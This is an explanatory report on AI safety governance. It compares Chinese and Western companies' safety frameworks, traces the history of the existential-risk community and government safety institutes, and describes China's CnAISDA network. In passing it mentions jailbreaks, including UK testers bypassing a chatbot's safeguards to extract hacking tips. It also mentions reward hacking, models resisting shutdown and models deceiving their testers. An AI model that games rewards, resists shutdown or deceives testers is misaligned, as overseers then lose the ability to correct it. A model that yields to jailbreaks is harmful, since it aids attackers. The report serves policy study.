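These scores allow a rough check of Labenz's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the American lead. (Anthropic sponsors his podcast.) If Google DeepMind counts as American, the American average is 1.78 and the Chinese average is 0.74. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33, narrowing the gap by a little under half. Labenz is partly right, but the index mostly grades company practices, and he was also talking about how easily users can jailbreak the models.

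Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Reviewers for the previous edition (2025) praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require or encourage, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. But strict regulation does not guarantee a good score, since Mistral came last despite the EU's AI Act.

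### The frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several regions promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks from their models and what they would do if those risks became intolerable. By November 2025 at least 12 companies worldwide had such frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

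Most of the large American signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, published a frontier AI safety policy, as did Google DeepMind in London. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American testing organisation METR, also covers xAI, Nvidia, Magic and Canada's Cohere. The policies vary widely. Nvidia and Cohere, for example, emphasise risks in particular fields of use and don't focus solely on catastrophe.

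In the EU, Mistral signed the Seoul commitment but received an F for its safety frameworks in 2026. The grade combines four indicators, so it does not prove that the company published nothing. The record is clearer for Chinese companies. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories, including Zhipu, had kept the commitment, and Labenz found the same in July 2026. DeepSeek was not a signatory.

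In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that closely resembles the Seoul text. DeepSeek signed it, but not the slightly expanded version that followed in July 2025. That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published the nearest Chinese equivalent to a company framework. It defines yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as thresholds beyond which developers should suspend work or withdraw a model. The framework does not bind the companies that build most of China's leading models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates the laboratory's tests.

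Publishing a framework is also easier than keeping to it. Labenz points out that Anthropic has since removed from its policy firm commitments about what it would do once its models reached certain levels of risk. After xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, the watchdog The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken California law by not publishing required safety information, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

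### Low concern, or rules for services

Concordia's 2026 review of ten major Chinese developers found that only five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, and not for every release, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The companies may care little about catastrophic risk, but their commercial position may also be part of the reason. Labenz's impression was that established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent did more than start-ups, which were mainly trying to catch up. He suggests that Meta was in a similar situation when it released its models openly, reasoning that rivals had offered the same abilities for a year without disaster.

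Alternatively, Chinese companies and regulators may divide the work differently. China mainly regulates services offered to the public, while the American debate is more about what a model could do, whoever uses it. A Chinese company must register a public AI service with the internet regulator, the CAC, which reviews it after provincial officials do. Since July 2026, platforms that host chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users have also had to file a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create their own chatbot characters before the rule took effect.

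Regulating the service can make a model look less safe in tests than it is in use, because tests may not include the service's filters. When Labenz asked Chinese apps sensitive questions, an answer sometimes began to appear and was then replaced by a refusal, evidently by a separate filter. Concordia tests models through the developer's own interface where it can, which would include any filters there, but a consumer app may have others, and tests on downloaded weights include none of these filters.

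The Chinese state also writes many of the kinds of standards that American companies write for themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen as chair of a working group on AI safety under the national committee TC260. His deputies include officials from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Labenz's best guess is that a Chinese company might regard publishing its own standards as overstepping.

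This helps to explain the missing documents, though companies that signed at Seoul had agreed to publish their own frameworks. It explains weak safeguards less convincingly, because the state has not yet made up for them. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar whose interview ChinAI summarises, says that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government. A Chinese standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. Many of the service rules are about content, and a filter that catches political speech may not catch a request for help with a pathogen.

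Open-weight models are the biggest problem for a regulatory system based on services. People in China told Labenz that models with trillions of parameters need far more hardware than a laptop, so businesses will run them and regulators can supervise those businesses. That is a fair point about a lone user in distress, but a criminal group or a foreign government could rent the hardware. Chinese officials could press domestic cloud companies to remove a dangerous model, but copies abroad would remain in circulation.

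Remler goes further and calls China's AI governance system a tool of political control, not safety "in the Western sense". He cites the 2025 edition of TC260's framework, which lists challenges to the social order as a risk. His description is incomplete, because the same edition made preventing loss of control over AI a governing principle.

A direct test would put the same dangerous requests to a Chinese company's downloadable model and to its public app. If the app refused far more, the company could clearly build safeguards, and the weakness would be in the model it releases for download. If both complied, the division of labour would be a poor excuse. Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict their models. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had staged the release of GLM-5.3 and that the start-up Moonshot was curbing cyber offence in Kimi.

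## How specialist communities formed in the United States and Europe

Much of the Western safety research that Chinese scientists now cite grew out of a few small non-profits, internet forums and university centres. In the early 2000s, few academics took seriously the idea that AI might end humanity. In the United States, people who took it seriously mostly worked outside universities with private funding, while in Britain they found positions at universities. In continental Europe, parliaments and courts had dealt with hazardous technologies for decades, and groups concerned with AI catastrophe appeared later and remained smaller.

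### American non-profits and online forums

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, at Oxford, and the self-taught American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He first wanted to hasten superhuman AI, but came to believe it would probably be disastrous unless its makers worked out beforehand how to give it the right goals.

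The discussion took place largely online. Anders Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Bostrom's institute helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and that the forum LessWrong grew out of it. Contributors could post a long argument about AI and get criticism within hours, without first persuading an editor that the subject was respectable.

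Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution says such a small group could keep going because a few people with a strange idea had to convince only one wealthy patron, and could then pursue it for a decade. Bostrom's group was part of a university and had less freedom at first. It had three salaried researchers besides its director. Academics from outside the group sat on its appointment panels, and staff took on less relevant research to bring in money.

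Relying on a patron also has drawbacks. Weak work can continue because the patron likes it, and good work can stop if the funding ends. Oxford academics and company engineers also did much of the field's early work, so Labenz goes too far in crediting American non-profits with essentially the whole Western field.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure and maximise the good that donations and careers do, brought in recruits and donors. It focused at first on poverty in developing countries. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, as AI advanced, many members turned to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority of our time.

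The longtermist argument is partly arithmetic. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could save. The argument assumes that people who may never exist count as much as people alive today. It also assumes that someone can tell whether a project lowers the chance of extinction by that much or raises it.

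### Safety teams and outside testers

Engineers needed safety problems they could run experiments on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five. One was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that people cannot easily check. The other three were harmful side effects, safe exploration, and reliability when conditions differ from those in training.

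People moved between Oxford and the companies. Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference held by Bostrom's institute in 2011, soon after he co-founded DeepMind. Jan Leike spent time at the institute and later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021.

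In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes the successes of AI workers' activism to their coherent shared culture and to their strong bargaining power, since many employers wanted a small supply of skilled people. His explanation implies that these workers will lose influence if they become easier to replace. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the community he described was close to his own.

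A company decides what its safety team may publish. Independent evaluators such as METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London have more freedom, though they depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Many smaller groups share offices at hubs such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. Speakers at the Tsinghua launch that Labenz attended counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and named these two as examples to follow.

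### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with a three-year grant from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Its first major project, which the EU funded, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI was only one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. A year later Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

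Some of FHI's most useful work was about method. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake may matter more than the result. Suppose physicists put the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the planet at one in a billion. If one such calculation in 1,000 is badly wrong, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in 10,000, mistakes alone contribute a risk of one in ten million, 100 times the physicists' figure. The three applied this reasoning to real accelerators and found that earlier risk analyses were somewhat flawed.

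FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It preferred to start work on neglected subjects and then let others take them over. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's rules and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The faculty had by then frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He recalls that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get it paid into FHI's account. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but the university found it too difficult to accept a grant for hiring outside programmers.

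Others put part of the blame on FHI. Ough reports that it had a reputation for thinking itself above university procedures. Its staff travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, complained in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty also valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared more about ideas that might improve the world.

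In January 2023 a scandal made matters worse. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, found a 1996 email in which Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, and the university suspended him. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

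According to Bostrom, the university said that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email played no part. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, which partly supports this account. The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject, since in late 2024 it still housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions but published in a more conventional academic style.

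The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, became its first executive director. Sandberg describes FHI and CSER as siblings that shared a subject but approached it differently.

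Both centres had close ties to Westminster. Several junior FHI researchers worked in government on secondment, and Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book on existential risk at the United Nations in 2021. When ministers set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, Britain already had specialists to recruit. AISI lists senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford among its early technical staff.

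### Precaution and law on the continent

In continental Europe, concern about dangerous technology usually reached politics through public institutions, such as those for technology assessment, in which a parliament employs or commissions specialists to study a technology's likely effects before it legislates. The US Congress pioneered the practice in 1972 but closed its office in 1995. The European Parliament and the German Bundestag set up their own offices in 1987 and 1990. Assessors usually begin with a technology that is in use or close to it and study its effects on jobs, health, rights and the environment, so a machine that nobody has built but that might kill everyone does not fit easily into their work.

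The precautionary principle allows regulators to act against a serious possible harm before scientists have proved it is real. The principle came from German environmental policy in the 1970s and entered the EU's founding treaties in 1992. EU law applies it to genetically modified crops by requiring companies to get approval before planting or selling them.

This principle of EU law is less helpful when delay also causes deaths. An AI model might speed up the search for new medicines and also help someone design a virus, so both releasing and withholding it could be dangerous. The European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, gave the British institute FHI €2 million to look for an alternative that would better guide decisions under such deep uncertainty.

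Specialist groups have formed alongside these institutions. In Sweden, Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research after FHI closed. SaferAI in France and the KIRA Center in Germany work on AI policy, and the Simon Institute in Geneva focuses on the United Nations. People from outside the EU also helped bring catastrophic risk into EU rules. The American-based Future of Life Institute lobbied in Brussels for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and non-Europeans helped write the EU's code of practice, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups.

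France also has a government institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that France, like Canada and India, brought existing organisations together under a joint mandate, whereas Britain and the United States created new bodies. Singer and colleagues add that many of the newer institutes focus less on catastrophic risk than the first ones did.

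### Government bodies in late 2026

The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its testers bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. They passed the results to the company, which tried to fix the problem and reported back. The institute depends on this kind of cooperation because it cannot compel a company to submit a model or change one.

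The American body is smaller and has been much less stable. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation, pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

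In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that some critics fear the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

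The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That seems overstated, because NIST has since listed guidance, issued under the centre's new name, on handling incidents during AI training and testing. But the public cannot learn from guidance for developers how particular American models performed in safety tests, and Congress began asking in August why reports on those results had stopped.

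The centre's budget is also small for its duties. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew how much the centre needed. The think tank IFP estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year.

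The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, but only one of the five original units dealt with safety, and most staff were to work on other tasks, such as promoting European AI.

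| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | Small team, acting head | About 140 planned in 2024 for all tasks |
| Yearly budget | About eight times the US figure | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand it |
| Penalties | None | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
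| Main catastrophic risks | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons | The AI Act's systemic risks, including loss of control |

These bodies differ in their remits as much as in their powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and does not mention loss of control. It also asks them to look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' systems, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and secure American dominance of international standards. A body with such commercial duties may struggle to convince foreigners that its tests of Chinese models are impartial, even when they are.

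President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate federal policy, but like the centre, it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It therefore does not make up for the centre's lack of powers.

### Critics of the existential-risk community

The best-known critics are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, who found Bostrom's email. In 2024 they argued that the AI safety movement grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They see the bundle as a second wave of the eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their argument to criticise AI companies' safety policies. Companies designed these policies internally, without public deliberation.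 The policies require action only when a model reaches certain levels of catastrophic risk, so racist harms never trigger a duty to act.

Gebru and Torres are right about much of the history. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online group that wanted to radically improve human biology, and FHI began by studying human enhancement. But the origins of an idea do not show whether it is true. For example, an engineer can test whether a model resists shutdown without holding any view about transhumanism.

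The complaint that the field is too close to the companies is more convincing. Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers move between non-profits, companies and government institutes, and may hesitate to offend a future employer. Defenders can reply that without these contacts, outsiders would know much less about unreleased models. That is a good reason to want access, but a law could provide it without making testers depend on a company's goodwill.

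Others object that the field distracts from harm AI already causes. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites research arguing that the field's focus on technology marginalised AI's complex effects on society. It also reports that the field has since widened to include technical work on governance and system safety, which examines the people and organisations around a model as well as the model itself. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) likewise draws on long experience in making aircraft and medicines safe, and on writing about human extinction.

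Some of this work addresses present and future harms at once. A safeguard that is hard to get round can stop an ordinary fraudster today and might stop someone who wants to make a pathogen later. But research on loss of control does little to fix other problems, such as biased hiring tools. Research on present harms competes with research on future ones for grants and officials' time, but the critics would need to show that money or attention moved from one to the other, since both fields may have grown as AI became more important.

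### What studies of the field have found

Sociologists call such a group an epistemic community: experts who share beliefs, methods and aims and use them to influence policy. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the concept in an ethnography of AI safety, observing online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These traits helped a relatively small group gain a large influence on policy, but also created a risk that its members would all think alike.

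The ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues is good evidence about the part of the field with roots in effective altruism, which they studied, but weaker evidence about company engineers or EU officials, who may seldom use the forums. In his insider history of FHI, Sandberg can describe meetings that no outsider attended, but he calls the account neither unbiased nor complete.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have also formed separate communities. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they often use the same words, such as "alignment", for different problems and with different motives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, as summarised in *Studying People to Study AI*, identify four ways the two groups deal with each other: confronting each other openly, ignoring each other, working side by side on separate problems, and trying to connect the two fields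 while remaining critical of both.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct requiring safety researchers to share their materials publicly and let outsiders verify their claims. This would make it easier to catch errors that a close-knit group had missed. It would have less effect on the choice of subjects, because the same few funders could still decide which questions researchers had time to study.

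## How a specialist community formed in China

Most of the people who built China's field of catastrophic AI risk already held senior posts when they took up the subject, among them professors, directors of state-backed laboratories and a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The group relied on its standing with officials and on invitations from abroad, whereas American researchers had relied on private patrons and internet forums. In 2025 its members launched CnAISDA, a national network that has so far held meetings and promoted company pledges but has not tested models itself.

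### A few scientists before ChatGPT

Huang Tiejun, the Peking University professor who later signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Logogram describes him as generally hopeful. He thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted it could be either an angel or a devil.

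By the late 2010s, other Chinese technical experts had begun to worry about catastrophic risks, according to Singer and colleagues. In 2019 Fu Ying, the former vice minister, led the drafting of principles that said AI should be safe and controllable. Two years later a committee advising the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control. At the time, regulators were focused on more immediate matters, mainly recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and political content.

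Also in 2021, Huang, the computer scientist Gao Wen and five colleagues published "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of AGI. They drew on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and traced the danger to three sources: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that people cannot control. They recommended understanding AI systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers design and train them.

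Logogram finds much of the article confused. In one passage "consciousness" seems to mean a humanlike ability to learn efficiently, which developers should aim for, but elsewhere it is what lets a machine evade control. The article also calls evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeatedly varying it and keeping the best versions, a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values. A paragraph later it says this is extremely difficult and only copying a whole human brain would work. The article is therefore good evidence that senior Chinese scientists took AGI seriously before ChatGPT, but not that they had a workable research programme. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Huang has led, did not become a major producer of safety research in the following years.

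### Foreign invitations in 2023

In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That October Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in convening more than 20 experts at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire. Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang Yaqin headed, lists Zeng Yi and the BAAI adviser Zhang Hongjiang among the signatories of the resulting statement. It called AI safety a global common interest that deserved public and private investment.

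Two weeks later the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. Its decision to invite China was controversial, but Singer and colleagues argue that such invitations helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though a lower priority than economic growth. This is plausible, because once foreign governments were holding summits on the subject, a Chinese professor could argue that China needed a say in these discussions without first convincing officials that AI might kill everyone. Beijing had also announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier, so the professors were offering something that diplomats already wanted.

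Interest in the dangers might have grown without the summit, however, because ChatGPT had appeared only a year before and Chinese companies were building rivals to it. The summit's effect on institutions is easier to trace, because Chinese experts began to seek a national safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs.

### From rival bids to a network

The fullest account of what happened next is the June 2025 Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and examined hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. These methods work well for studying events that happened largely out of public view, but less well for showing why China's leaders approved the project, particularly if many of the interviewees had promoted it and had reason to think it important.

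The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to remarks by Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. In July the Party's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in the decision of their Third Plenum, which set economic and social goals for the next five years. They didn't say which risks they meant, but discussed the system alongside public safety problems such as pandemics.

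Rumours of an institute then spread, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become it. Some websites already claimed to represent one. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. CnAISDA launched publicly five months later, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

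Tsinghua's policy institute, which Xue leads, names eight founding members in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

| Founding member | Kind of body | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Provides the network's address, phone number and several leaders |
| Peking University | University | Helps to run a Beijing laboratory on AI safety |
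| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed research organisation | Brings researchers together and evaluates models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests models for frontier risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped to organise the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Employs Zeng Yi |
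| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and organises company pledges |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research body under the industry ministry | Had done little on international AI policy |

A network let the government avoid choosing a winner among the rival bidders and let each member keep its existing work. CCID differs from the other members in that it mostly provides research and services to the government and to industry bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to handle administration, or to represent industrial development among members who care more about safety.

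Tsinghua is the centre of the network, partly because its leading figures are unusually well connected. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi once praised his scientific work in a public letter. Xue advises the State Council. Fu runs Tsinghua's security studies centre and became the main public advocate for CnAISDA, although CnAISDA's website did not list her when the Carnegie study appeared. Their standing seems to let them speak bluntly. In a 2024 speech in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "we are going to be eliminated" if nobody acts. But university presidents in China are generally Party officials, so Tsinghua's research priorities are unlikely to differ much from national ones.

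### What CnAISDA is for

CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign experts and safety institutes. It leaves model testing to its members, whereas Britain's institute tests models itself. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, and its website was only in English, according to an article the Carnegie researchers published in AI Frontiers later in 2025. Without staff, it could not do much testing, whatever its leaders believed about the danger. The British institute started with £50 million a year.

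CnAISDA's legal relationship with the state is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had been "established with government support", and Singer and colleagues guessed that the support came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency. An official from the commission later publicly confirmed that the government backed the network. This makes it more than an informal group of academics, but Singer and colleagues found no sign that it was taking on regulatory duties in China.

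Singer and colleagues also see a strategy in the name. The English version puts "safety" before "development" and the Chinese version reverses the order, perhaps because foreigners want to hear about safety and officials at home care more about growth. This may be reading too much into a translation. The day after the launch, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance put development first in the title of its English report, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

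The English and Chinese versions of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris differ in a more important way. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks", while the Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The English version is more demanding because setting a threshold means naming a level of danger in advance. Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risks. France and India had not done so when they announced their own bodies a month earlier, at least with regard to losing control of advanced AI.

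Both versions also say that the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper article in which Fu announced the network and defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find faults. Her argument is fair for faults that developers can fix in the next version, but transparency doesn't help with a released model that can already guide someone through making a weapon.

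### Activities since the launch

Singer and colleagues proposed WAIC in July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on whether top leaders would take frontier safety seriously there and whether concrete commitments would follow. CnAISDA hosted a plenary session there on 26 July. 汪 (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Turing Award winners Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson attended. A deputy mayor of Shanghai and the head of a research centre under the National Development and Reform Commission gave speeches.

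At the session, CAICT and other members released the expanded version of the companies' safety pledge, and CAICT promised to follow up with disclosures and tests. The proposed test had a mixed result, because Premier Li Qiang spoke of human control at the conference and commitments followed, but they were voluntary.

At WAIC in July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed evening workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance counted more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's progress in automating safety tests. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "maturity model"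 for grading safety capabilities.

This programme was more technical than the Paris launch, but the tests speakers described came from member institutions, and the published account mentions no joint testing with a foreign institute. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have, which was evidently still an open question 17 months after CnAISDA was set up.

American policy may be one obstacle to joint work. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but as AI Frontiers points out, the limits on technical AI work are unclear, and cautious American researchers may stay away. Other countries are less constrained. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

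### Why the work sits in universities and state laboratories

Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution came back from two weeks in China in July 2026 with the impression that non-profits there have a much narrower role than American ones. Most seemed to provide services that address widely recognised social problems. Founders need government approval, non-profits cannot engage in political activism, and donors prefer conventional causes.

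Researchers who worry about AI in China therefore usually need a university or state laboratory to employ them. Labenz found the professors he met much like American professors, in that they had advanced their careers step by step and did not want to seem strange. He asked one who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did that. The professor's colleagues also did not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario, because its treatment of US–China rivalry made it "too political".

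Labenz's evidence is anecdotes from a visit. He does not speak Chinese and agreed not to name the people he spoke to, so nobody can check how typical they were. His claim that Chinese academia took up AI safety faster than American academia is particularly doubtful, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had co-authors from Stanford and Berkeley in 2016. But his account of careers fits the Carnegie study, in which nearly every important figure has a university chair or a state post.

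Local government has also created places for such careers. Zeng directs Beijing-AISI, a city institute that describes its work as monitoring and evaluating risks, developing safeguards and building safe foundation models. Beijing has set up a key laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", the problem of ensuring that AI far more capable than people still acts as people intend. The Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to the Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. In May 2026 BAAI, several universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences released FlagSafe, a platform that combines projects on attacking models, defending them and studying their internal workings (Taibo, *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released*, 2026). BAAI may be starting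 to address the criticism that its leaders talked about safety more than its researchers studied it.

Businesses employ some specialists too. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for safeguarding AI systems. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the testing company Fangcun AI, warned in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* that models capable of autonomous attacks could eventually threaten critical infrastructure. He wants developers to build in safety from the start rather than fix faults later. Both men may well be right about the risks, but their companies profit when customers agree with them.

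Institutional careers give professors students, a secure salary and sometimes a seat on a committee that advises ministers, but they also narrow the choice of subjects and tactics. Labenz found Chinese safety work less speculative than American work and more concerned with reliability and protecting minors. A Chinese professor can publish a paper on models that deceive their testers, but could hardly organise a public campaign to make the government halt AI development.

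### Concordia AI as a partial exception

Concordia AI, based in Beijing and led by Brian Tse, is the closest Chinese counterpart to the small specialist groups of Berkeley and London. It is neither a university nor a state body. Its staff track Chinese research and policy, rate the risks of Chinese and foreign models, and bring experts together. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first International AI Safety Report. Foreigners who write about AI safety in China rely heavily on Concordia because it publishes in Chinese and English.

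Concordia is organisationally independent but has much less independence in the political role it can play. It publishes results that embarrass Chinese companies, and Labenz saw no sign that this had caused it difficulty, but criticising a company's safeguards is less sensitive than criticising the Party's AI policy. Concordia also works closely with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The partnership helps its ideas reach a major laboratory, but also gives it a reason to avoid confrontation.

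### The safety hub at Tsinghua

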